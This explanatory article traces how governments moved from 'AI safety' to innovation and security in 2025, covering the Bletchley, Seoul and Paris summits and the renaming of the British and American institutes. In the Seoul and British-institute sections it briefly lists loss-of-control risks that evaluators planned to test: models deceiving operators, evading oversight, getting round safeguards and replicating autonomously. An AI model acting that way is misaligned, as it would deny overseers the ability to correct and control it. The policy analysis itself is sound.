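# The turn from AI safety to innovation and security in 2025, and what it did to government risk assessment

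## What governments meant by AI safety before 2025

In 2023 and 2024, governments used "AI safety" to mean the study and prevention of harm from artificial intelligence (AI). These harms ranged from biased decisions about tenants to the loss of human control over very capable machines. Britain and South Korea hosted international summits on AI safety, and Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced models. In 2025 governments moved away from the word "safety". France called the next summit an "action" summit, Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States replaced it with "standards and innovation". Ministers talked more about growth and national security, and critics feared that governments would stop looking at some of the dangers they had promised to examine.

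The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, is the fullest statement of what governments meant by AI safety before 2025. It defined AI safety as the work of understanding, preventing and reducing the harm that AI does, whether or not anyone intends it. The definition covered harm to single people as well as to whole nations, and it included psychological, social and economic damage as well as physical injury. AI security had a much narrower meaning, which was protecting AI systems from attackers who want to disrupt, damage or steal from them. Both were within the institute's scope from the start.

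A few terms recur in the official documents of the period. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as through fraud, cyber-attacks or work on weapons. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop a system. Societal harms are those that spread across a population, such as biased decisions, manipulation, false information and dependence on chatbots. Most of the documents concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, although the British government also included single-task systems that could do great harm.

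### How a government commissions an assessment

A government can order or pay for a study of AI risk in three ways. It can set up its own institute to run evaluations, or structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The British institute, for example, committed to testing how much a model can help a cyber-criminal. It can ask outside scientists to review the published research, as Britain did when it commissioned the International AI Safety Report from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. Or it can tell an existing agency what to measure. President Joe Biden did this with an executive order of 30 October 2023, which assigned tasks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. One task was to write a companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or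 use AI (NIST, 2023).

An institute can produce new measurements, but only where its staff have the necessary skill and access. Reviewers can cover any subject scientists have published on, but they run no tests themselves. An agency's instructions last until a president withdraws them. All three work from a remit, a list of subjects that someone has drawn up, and changing it can end the study of a risk even if no one has found that the risk is small.

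### The British road to Bletchley

Catastrophic risk became part of this agenda late, at least in Britain. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a decade of British policy in which legislators worried mainly about unfair outcomes from existing systems. A House of Commons committee raised the problem of bias in 2016. Two years later a House of Lords committee discussed superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". By 2021 ministers were calling their approach to digital regulation "pro-innovation", and their National AI Strategy that year covered catastrophic dangers only in a section at the end.

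ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, strengthened doubts about that approach. In April 2023 the government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce and gave it an initial £100 million. The body was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and then, in November, became the AI Safety Institute. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* noted at the time that this was already its third name.

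Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the safety institute in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) promised that it would test new types of AI, "exploring all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". The dangers he listed were chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse and, last, the loss of control over a superintelligence, which he thought very unlikely. The speech already contained the two themes of 2025, innovation and security. Sunak declined to "rush to regulate" because, he said, Britain believes in innovation, and he argued that only governments can properly assess risks to national security.

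### What the countries agreed at Bletchley Park

The first global AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on a statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

The signatories described two levels of risk. AI was already in use in housing, employment, health and justice, where they affirmed the need to address fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and human rights. They also saw danger in the intentional misuse of frontier systems and in "unintended issues of control", above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they feared that these systems would amplify disinformation. They wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" only in relation to frontier AI. They described both levels as urgent, but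 the agenda at the end of the declaration deals with frontier risk. Countries would build a shared scientific understanding of it and develop policies, safety tests and public-sector expertise in response. For everyday harms, the signatories mostly welcomed work already under way in other international bodies. They also asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

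Delegates did not agree on which risks should come first. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants regarded misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing". Others suggested that AI's wider effects on society might also be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. Many wanted governments to tackle current and future harms at the same time. This is the host government's own account and may understate how sharply delegates disagreed.

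The summit also produced two commitments on risk assessment, neither of them legally binding. Participating countries agreed to develop state-led evaluation, and the companies agreed to support independent tests of their next models. The Center for AI Safety counted eight leading developers that would give several governments early access. Some participants suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before deployment in certain circumstances, and the chair listed that idea among the policies for later summits to discuss.

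Sunak proposed a scientific panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the world's governments. The countries at Bletchley backed a "State of the Science" report, with Bengio as chair of the writing group, representatives of the participating countries as advisers, and a secretariat inside the British institute. The report was to summarise existing research on the risks of advanced AI and make no policy recommendations. An interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, was published before the next summit. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government promised another edition in time for the summit in France.

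### What Seoul added

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. They called it the AI Seoul Summit, dropping "safety" from the title nine months before the Paris summit. The Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol published a joint article shortly before the summit opened on "innovation, safety, and inclusivity", in that order.

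Leaders of ten countries and the European Union then signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a longer statement with a chapter on each goal, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The innovation chapter covered investment, research, the use of AI in public services and industry, access to resources for small firms, and energy consumption. The inclusivity chapter covered a fair share of the benefits, education, and help for developing countries. Little of this was new after Bletchley, where the signatories had already mentioned development and the digital divide, but innovation and inclusivity now ranked equally with safety as aims of the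 meeting.

The chapter on safety was more specific than anything in the Bletchley text. Ministers named two ways in which a frontier model could pose "severe risks". It could give meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying or adapting itself without permission. Ministers planned to define, before the summit in France, the thresholds at which such risks would become severe unless developers took precautions. They also wrote of guarding against "the full spectrum of AI risks" and mentioned privacy and human rights. But the official vocabulary had narrowed somewhat before any of the renamings. The Bletchley signatories had used the word "bias", but neither that word nor "disinformation" appears in any of the three Seoul texts.

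Leaders in Seoul also said they aimed to link their institutes in an international network to share methods, data sets and information about models. NIST announced that the American institute would convene its counterparts in the San Francisco area later in the year, and the network first met there in November 2024.

### The four priorities of the British institute

The summit texts are short and diplomatic. The British institute's founding paper is more detailed, because officials had to tell Parliament what a new public body would test. The paper lists four priorities for early evaluations.

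| Priority | What the evaluations were to examine |
|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Help for malicious actors with cyber-crime, biological or chemical science, human persuasion, large-scale disinformation campaigns and the acquisition of weapons |
| Societal impacts | Psychological impacts, privacy harms, manipulation and persuasion, biased outputs and reasoning, impacts on democracy and on trust in institutions, systemic discrimination |
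| System safety and security | The limits of current safeguards, including the ways in which attackers break them or exploit insecure model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and possible remedies |
| Loss of control | The ability to deceive human operators, to replicate autonomously and to adapt to human attempts to intervene; possibly also the use of AI to create more powerful AI |

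A "dual-use" ability, such as knowledge of chemistry, can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. The dual-use priority corresponds roughly to misuse. Bias, systemic discrimination, privacy and democracy were explicitly listed under societal impacts and had the same formal rank as weapons and loss of control.

The headings overlap. Persuasion appears under both dual-use capabilities and societal impacts, and large-scale disinformation falls under dual-use capabilities, although Sunak had counted misinformation among the social harms. A government could therefore drop the societal heading and still test persuasion as a form of misuse, whereas discrimination and privacy are listed only under the societal heading.

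Societal impacts also called for a different method, and were probably the hardest of the four priorities to turn into a test that produces a clear number. Before a model is released, testers can ask it for help with a cyber-attack or attack its safeguards, but an effect on trust in institutions shows up only after many people have used the system. Officials therefore expected to do part of this work after release, with usage data and incident reports, and to build on research at bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Elsewhere in the paper they proposed research into tools that would search training data for bias and into ways of measuring the "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects" of AI on society.

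These were all plans, and officials wrote that early evaluations would "likely" cover the four areas and reserved the right to adjust the institute's activities. The institute was not a regulator, so it would not declare any system safe and would have no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The government promised to fund the institute at its 2024 to 2025 level every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money.

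### The American institute

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, while she was in Britain for the summit. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the institute, inside NIST, would write guidelines and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous capabilities and carry out red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. It would also prepare technical guidance for regulators on transparency, privacy, watermarks for AI-generated content and "harmful algorithmic discrimination". Biden had given discrimination a prominent place in his executive order two days earlier. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has a part on equity and civil rights that focuses mainly on justice, healthcare and housing.

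The Commerce Department, which had to run the institute, described the job in more technical terms. Its *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists standards for safety, security and testing, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments in which researchers could "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts". The list does not include discrimination. The American remit was thus looser than the British one from the start, and its breadth varied between official documents.

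Money was also short. The Center for AI Safety noted that Congress had appropriated nothing for the institute and that only about 20 people at NIST worked on emerging technologies and responsible AI. NIST turned to outsiders for help. In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups that would contribute to guidelines for red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, security and watermarks (NIST, 2024). Its members included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, as well as chipmakers and banks (Shepardson, 2024).

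The institute published its strategy during the Seoul summit. The American National Standards Institute's summary of it, *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), describes risks ranging from national security and public safety to individual rights. In August 2024 the safety institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give its staff access to major new models before and after public release and have them work with the companies on research into the risks. Other parts of the 2023 programme also moved forward, including work on the societal harm from AI-generated content. By October 2024 the Commerce Department had delivered a final report on standards and techniques for dealing with such content, and NIST had launched a challenge to develop methods of detecting it, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024).

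### The three changes of 2025

- **10–11 February 2025:** France hosts the third global summit in Paris as the AI Action Summit, a name that the leaders in Seoul had already used.
- **14 February 2025:** The British government renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI).
- **June 2025:** The US Commerce Department turns its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

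## The French case: a wider agenda of public interest, work and investment

France volunteered to host a summit after Bletchley, and President Emmanuel Macron appointed Anne Bouverot, an engineer with a doctorate in AI, as his special envoy to prepare it. In a July 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), she explained the change of name from "safety" to "action". She said the word "safety" tends to focus attention on the risks, which stops people from being "on the front foot". She also thought that after two summits people needed to see that governments were not "just meeting to meet". Companies had already made voluntary commitments, and Bouverot wanted to check how those were going rather than seek new ones.

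### What the organisers thought was missing

Bouverot also found the earlier agenda remote from most people's lives. If a summit is about frontier models and attempts to break them, she asked, "What does that mean for citizens around the world?" She preferred to talk about detecting cancers, changing education and dealing with climate change. Before her appointment, she co-chaired a French government commission on AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, the commission's report called existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) hypothetical. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Bouverot promised to move the subject "from science fiction to reality".

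She gave one argument for this calmer view when her interviewer raised that day's Microsoft and CrowdStrike computer outage. She said that chatbots such as ChatGPT are not critical systems, because a user who gets no answer is annoyed but no flight is delayed. Governments, she argued, should therefore look at particular uses, such as AI in the airline industry. This is a reasonable point about unreliable systems, but it does not address misuse, because a chatbot can help an attacker without running anything critical.

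Most countries had also taken no part in the discussion. The organisers counted seven countries, including France, that took part in all the major international AI initiatives and 119 that took part in none. The Bletchley meeting had room for 100 people from 30 countries, while the Paris summit had more than 1,000 participants from more than 100, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Bouverot wanted to help countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia take part in AI by giving them access to computing power, data and practical training.

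Work and energy were the other large gaps. Bouverot thought jobs were disappearing more slowly than people had feared, but that about 80 per cent of them were changing. She gave no source for that figure. In her view, workers would need retraining, and employers would have to win the unions' support. The organisers cited forecasts that the AI sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023, and called this "not sustainable".

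The last part of the French agenda was Europe's own industry. Macron wrote in the AI Action Summit press kit that the future of AI was a question of sovereignty and strategic independence, and the organisers objected to the concentration of the market in a few private hands. The Carnegie Endowment had already warned that France would need to convince others that it was not simply protecting its would-be champions. The press kit does little to remove that suspicion, since it puts four pages on French start-ups, researchers, tax credits and nuclear power before any account of the summit's aims. Even if France did want customers for its own companies, it could still be right that the market is too concentrated.

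As co-chair of the summit, India sat on the steering committee and in all five working groups, and co-chaired the group on global governance. Its prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for collective efforts on governance and standards that would "address risks and build trust" (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Macron said that he and Modi had wanted to chair the summit together because they both believed in AI at the service of humanity.

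### The investment pledges

On the evening of 10 February, Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. The money was to come from French and foreign investors over the following years and would pay for data centres, computing capacity and partnerships with large French companies. Macron did not break the sum down by investor or by year. He argued that, allowing for the size of the two markets, it was on the same scale as recent American announcements.

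Macron promoted France's electricity supply. He said that France gets more than three quarters of its power from nuclear plants and had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before, so it could supply data centres without depriving households. The government had found 35 sites for them. He adapted President Donald Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" to "plug, baby, plug". He promised to simplify regulation and to speed up permits by following the approach used to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral, with one person in charge and a fixed deadline. He also urged European companies to buy European.

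This is in tension with the organisers' alarm about energy, because low-carbon electricity reduces a data centre's emissions but not its power use. In the same speech, Macron promised to defend copyright, human creativity and children. CSIS noted that he chose these to represent the European model of AI, rather than the safety and fundamental rights on which the European Union had built its policy since 2020.

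A day later Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced €50 billion for a programme called InvestAI, on top of €150 billion that a group of more than 60 European companies and investors had pledged. All of this money was for building and using AI rather than assessing its risks.

### Where safety sat among the five tracks

More than 700 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society prepared the summit in five working groups, each with its own track:

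- **Public interest AI** planned shared data sets, open models and other resources that any country could use.
- **Future of work** dealt with productivity, conditions at work, training and talks between employers and unions.
- **Innovation and culture** combined the spread of AI through the economy with intellectual property, cultural diversity and support for reliable journalism.
- **Trust in AI**, which the press kit calls "Trusted AI", covered safety and security.
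- **Global governance** tried to bring some order to the many overlapping international initiatives.

Safety had been the subject of an earlier summit, but at the French summit it was part of one of five tracks. This trust track, led by the envoy Guillaume Poupard, covered AI's effect on cybersecurity, serious risks from malicious use, the manipulation of information, and ethics and discrimination. Akin's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, a law firm's guide, adds that the track was to rest on an objective scientific consensus about safety and security. The organisers' description of the track includes misuse but not loss of control, which had its own place in the British institute's plans.

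Safety also came up in the governance track. Singh and Verdier recount in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that 29 states, along with international organisations, companies and civil society groups, spent seven months looking for points of agreement on subjects including safety frameworks and ethics guidelines.

On safety, the organisers wrote that Bletchley had started the search for a scientific consensus and that the time had come for common standards and for technical solutions open to everybody. Some of this thinking came from a meeting of more than 45 specialists in San Francisco in November 2024. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that the meeting's recommendations informed the summit. They argue that open models and tools make AI safer because outsiders can inspect them and fix faults. They cite security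 software, where specialists generally accept that publishing a tool helps defenders more than attackers. It is far from obvious that this also holds for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The co-authors include staff of Hugging Face and Mistral, two companies with a commercial interest in open models.

### The Paris statement beside the Bletchley Declaration

On 11 February, governments issued a joint text, which the Élysée, the French president's office, published as the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Its concerns differ considerably from those in the declaration that the UK government published after Bletchley, fifteen months earlier.

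| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of frontier AI | A substantial risk, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | Not mentioned |
| Catastrophic harm | Possible, whether deliberate or accidental | Not mentioned |
| False information | Deceptive content, and disinformation that frontier AI may amplify | Risks to "information integrity" |
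| Bias, fairness and privacy | All three named | None of them named; human rights and gender equality are |
| Inequality | The digital divide and the development gap, as reasons to cooperate | An urgent need to "narrow the inequalities"; access is the first priority |
| Market concentration | Not mentioned | Something to avoid |
| Work | Employment, as one of several fields in which AI is in use | Effects on labour markets and the future of work, as a priority |
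| Environment | AI as a help with climate and clean energy | The energy use and sustainability of AI itself |

Market concentration is the only entirely new subject. The countries at Bletchley had already discussed employment, the climate and the digital divide, but mostly as fields where AI was used or could do good. In Paris, the signatories turned to AI's effects on the labour market and the environmental harm from the technology itself.

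The change in tone is just as large. The Bletchley text uses the word "risk" or "risks" more than fifteen times. The Paris text uses it once, in a promise to keep addressing the risks to information integrity. Most of the priorities its signatories set are benefits to secure, such as making AI accessible, letting innovation thrive and steering AI towards good jobs.

The statement dropped bias, fairness and privacy as well as biotechnology and loss of control, so it did not simply swap distant dangers for everyday ones. The phrase "human rights" may be broad enough to cover the first three, but the text contains no commitment to study biased decisions about tenants or job applicants. It still mentioned safety. The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, and noted the voluntary commitments that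 companies had made there. CSIS therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that the concept seems to have vanished from the official documents. But the statement no longer included any account of what could go wrong with the most capable models, or any promise to test them.

A footnote limits the Paris statement to civil applications of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", though the Bletchley Declaration does not state this limit explicitly. The footnote excludes military uses but not the misuse of civilian systems by criminals or terrorists, so it cannot explain why the statement omits cyber-attacks and biological weapons. Despite this limit, the signatories asked for a global reflection on AI that would include humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict.

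France's preferences for the summit did not change its legal duties. As the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, France is subject to the European Union's AI Act, which was to regulate both misuse and loss of control in powerful models.

### The assessments that Paris launched

At Bletchley, governments had agreed to test frontier models and to pay for a review of the science. In Paris they ordered no tests, and the new work was for observatories to collect data on how AI was already affecting jobs and electricity demand.

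The energy project had a clear owner in the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. The signatories welcomed an observatory to be run with the agency. It would gather worldwide data on AI's electricity needs and track uses of AI in the energy sector. Climate Action, which covered the summit, reported that the IEA's head, Fatih Birol, had promised to launch it on 10 April. The statement includes no budget for the observatory, but the IEA already had staff and a mandate for this sort of work.

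The project on employment was much looser. The signatories recognised a need for better knowledge of AI's impact on the job market and proposed a network of observatories to supply it. According to the AI Action Summit press kit, the network would connect existing international, national and private bodies so that they could share what they knew. They were also to develop ways of measuring the effects of algorithmic management, in which software assigns or supervises work. The statement names no lead body, budget or date for a first report. Without these, a network can easily end up only holding meetings. The summit also produced the Élysée's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), but the pledge is not a means of measuring AI's effects.

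Other plans came close to risk assessment. France and two UN bodies, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union, announced a Coalition for Sustainable AI. UNEP describes it as a place for dialogue and joint projects among companies and others involved in AI. Before the summit, the organisers had called for research into AI's environmental impact and for evaluations of models' environmental impact, which would add to what governments test. CSIS found no substantial commitments on the environment in the final statement. The organisers had also promised several studies of AI's actual impact on the integrity of information, but the statement only commits the signatories to continue addressing the problem.

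Between 250 and 300 AI developers and cybersecurity experts were due to spend half a day working through imagined cyber-crises involving AI systems. They would rehearse responding to an attack, without measuring what any particular model can do.

The best-funded result of the summit was probably the Public Interest AI Platform, whose nine founding countries include France, India, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria. It supports open data, models, training and computing power. Its activities include audit, but its purpose is to build things. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* identifies the foundation behind it as Current AI and quotes Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who saw promise in it if it received enough support and stayed independent.

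These observatories can track effects that no test of an unreleased model will show, such as how many clerks it puts out of work or how much power a million users will draw. Employment statistics, however, cannot reveal that a new model can help to design a pathogen. The summit did not end the older programme of tests. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* records that the international network of AI safety institutes held its second meeting there. But the leaders gave the institutes no new tasks and did not mention the network in their statement.

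### How the summit received the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and his colleagues finished the first full International AI Safety Report shortly before the summit. Officially, the organisers valued this kind of work. In their press kit, they credited the Bletchley summit with starting the search for "a solid scientific consensus", and scientists opened the week with a two-day conference near Paris.

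The report met a cool reception at the summit, according to two critical accounts published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* recalls that the organisers confined discussion of the report to a back room and that a speaker in the opening address dismissed existential risk as science fiction. It also describes talk of current harms as "notably muted". *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* describes banners in the main hall reading "Science, not Science Fiction" and concludes that the summit sidelined the roughly 100 scientists behind the report.

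CSIS gives a somewhat more positive account. It describes Bengio as "omnipresent" at the side events, around 100 over ten days, some of which dealt with loss of control. Participants could therefore hear about the report if they sought it out, but the leaders did not mention it in their statement. For future scientific advice, they referred to a planned independent panel under the United Nations, which would suit a summit that wanted all countries to take part.

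The promised check on the companies' safety commitments also produced little in public. According to CSIS, many of the companies that had signed commitments in Seoul had kept them, but none presented its safety framework in Paris. They showed new products instead.

### Who signed and who refused

The list of signatories to the Paris summit's AI declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) contains 58 states, including the Vatican, and two regional bodies, the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60. Most news reports said 61 countries had signed. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributes that figure to the Élysée, and Climate Action counted 61 countries plus the same two regional bodies. The published lists do not support either count. The Élysée's list of 11 February numbers 58 states but includes Estonia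 twice, which leaves 57. The Canadian copy removes the repetition and adds Cambodia. The Élysée's first version also listed the UN, several other organisations and a company, Hugging Face, which may have added to the confusion.

About twice as many states signed in Paris as at Bletchley, though the gain in diversity is smaller than it looks. All 27 members of the European Union signed individually in Paris, while only six had done so at Bletchley, where the Union signed for the rest. Another 15 states signed in Paris but were not at Bletchley, including Mexico, Morocco, Senegal, South Africa and Thailand. One of the 15, New Zealand, had since joined the Bletchley Declaration. China signed both texts. Six of the original Bletchley countries did not sign in Paris: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States.

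The British government said that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal well enough with harder questions of national security. Computer Weekly reported that a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer also told reporters that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests". The text gives the official explanation some support, since it does not mention cyber-attacks or biological weapons, the security risks that Britain had pressed at Bletchley.

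Not everyone believed this was the whole reason. In *Expert Comment*, the Oxford ethicists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, who welcomed the move away from existential threats, attributed the refusal to Britain's wish to stay close to the United States and its preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Their explanation is compatible with the first, and the government's brief remarks do not show how much each mattered.

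Britain's stated complaint was that the text contained too little about security. The United States reportedly objected to its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS. Vice President JD Vance also used his speech in Paris to attack "excessive regulation".

According to RUSI, The Times reported during the summit that the United States had demanded a statement that did not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final text mentions the environment and the UN several times but does not mention existential risk. American pressure may have contributed to that omission, but the French organisers had their own reasons for it, and the United States still did not sign.

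## The American case: opportunity first, and safety as a cover for censorship

Vice President JD Vance presented the Trump administration's view of AI at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. He told the delegates he had come "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the title of the conference "a couple of years ago". According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he made four points: American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and the technology should create jobs for American workers. The United States refused to sign the summit's statement, and a White House official told Shivaram (*Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*) that signing would be "inappropriate" before Trump had his own AI plan.

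### The case against precaution

Vance's main argument was about the harm of delay. He compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and feared that overregulation would deter people from taking the risks such a revolution needs. If he is right about the size of the benefit, every year of delay deprives people of higher wages and better medical treatment. Officials can easily overlook this loss, because drugs that nobody developed don't make the news the way harmful products do.

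He attributed America's lead to its open regulatory environment and expected the country to attract more than half of the roughly $700 billion the world would spend on AI in 2028. But American companies had kept their lead throughout the Biden years, so that lead is weak evidence that Biden's approach had held them back.

The military argument depends on what rivals do. Vance warned that authoritarian states had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance, and he promised to block such efforts. If those states continue, a country that slows down falls behind without making the world safer. The administration developed this point in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in the online policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The armed forces were to adopt AI "aggressively" to keep America's "global military preeminence". Officials also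 reasoned that, because the United States leads, the dangers in its frontier models probably preview what its adversaries will soon have. This reasoning supports testing American models carefully as well as building them quickly.

Vance also thought that regulation protects dominant companies. He said that smaller firms face endless legal costs under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and that some block European users to avoid them. A large company can spread such costs over many more customers. He suggested that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, politicians should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent.

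It is sensible to ask whether a company would profit from a safety rule, but the answer does not settle whether the danger is real, since the public may need the rule too. The argument also applies mainly to binding rules, but the US AI Safety Institute wrote voluntary guidance and tested models by agreement with OpenAI and Anthropic. Testing OpenAI's latest model seems unlikely to burden a start-up.

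The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, welcomed the speech on the day Vance gave it. R Street's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* called Biden's policy "fundamentally fear-based" and argued that heavy regulation of Western companies would leave a gap for autocratic governments to fill. It cited as a warning DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose recent success had surprised many Americans. Gregory Allen of CSIS also saw some reason to worry about overregulation, but he told Shivaram that abandoning safety and security altogether could give China an opportunity to lead on them.

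### Safety and free speech

Vance directed his complaint about censorship first at Europe. He objected to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires American companies to take down content and police what he called "so-called misinformation". He accepted that governments should protect a child from a predator online, but said that preventing adults from reading an opinion their government considers misinformation was "something quite different".

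A serious argument against governments testing models for misinformation is that someone has to decide which statements are false, and officials may have an interest in the answer when the statements concern their own policies. A company that hopes for government contracts might then adjust its model to please those officials, even if no law requires it. Testing whether a model can write malicious software does not raise this problem, because testers can check whether the software works.

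Vance's own examples are less convincing, because they were faults in commercial products and he did not connect them to any government test or safety standard. He recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women, and he blamed governments, businesses and non-profits for promoting "ahistorical social agendas" through AI.

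The free-speech argument also covers only some of the societal harms that governments had promised to study. For example, a tester can check a model for discrimination by sending it two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the results. This doesn't require judging anyone's opinions, so the administration would have needed another reason to stop such work.

### Withdrawn instructions and threatened staff

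Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in his first week in office. The order had given NIST much of its work on AI risk, but revoking it left the safety institute in place. On 23 January he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which gave officials 180 days to write the Action Plan.

The institute's future soon looked doubtful for another reason. On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts would fall on probationary employees, typically those in their first year of a federal job. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, pointed out that most of the institute's staff were probationary because the institute was so new. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced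 her departure two weeks earlier.

The figure of 500 referred to reported plans for dismissals, not completed ones. It was also unclear whether the administration was singling out work on safety. Axios noted that it was dismissing probationary employees across the whole federal government, and that the institute's staff might be among the easiest to fire. On the other hand, the institute's staff had not been invited to the Paris summit. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the planned cuts "a gift to China", appealing to the administration's own concern about competition with China.

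In March 2025, NIST gave members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, the outside group that Raimondo had announced in 2024, a new agreement that dropped the terms "AI safety" and "AI fairness". Outside researchers may still study these subjects, but they can infer from the deletions what sort of work the agency now wants from them. The practical effect is hard to trace. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

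### The centre's six tasks

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that he would turn the safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name. Members of both parties had already supported legislation to rename the institute, and Axios reported in February that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, intended to reintroduce a bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

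Lutnick did more than rename the centre. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The statement lists six tasks for the centre, which would stay inside NIST and become industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

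| Task | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards | Risk and standards |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security | Risk |
| Assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Rivals' AI |
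| Assess security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' AI | Risk and rivals' AI |
| Develop evaluation methods and carry out tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies | Risk |
| Represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and help to secure American dominance of international standards | Trade and standards |

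Four of the six tasks therefore concern risk, at least in part. The guidelines continue NIST's traditional work, but they now cover the security of AI systems, without the broader guidance on discrimination and privacy that the White House promised in 2023. The old institute also made voluntary agreements and tested for dangerous capabilities. The instruction to work with other departments specifies no particular risk, but given the partners chosen, most of this work will probably deal with defence and security.

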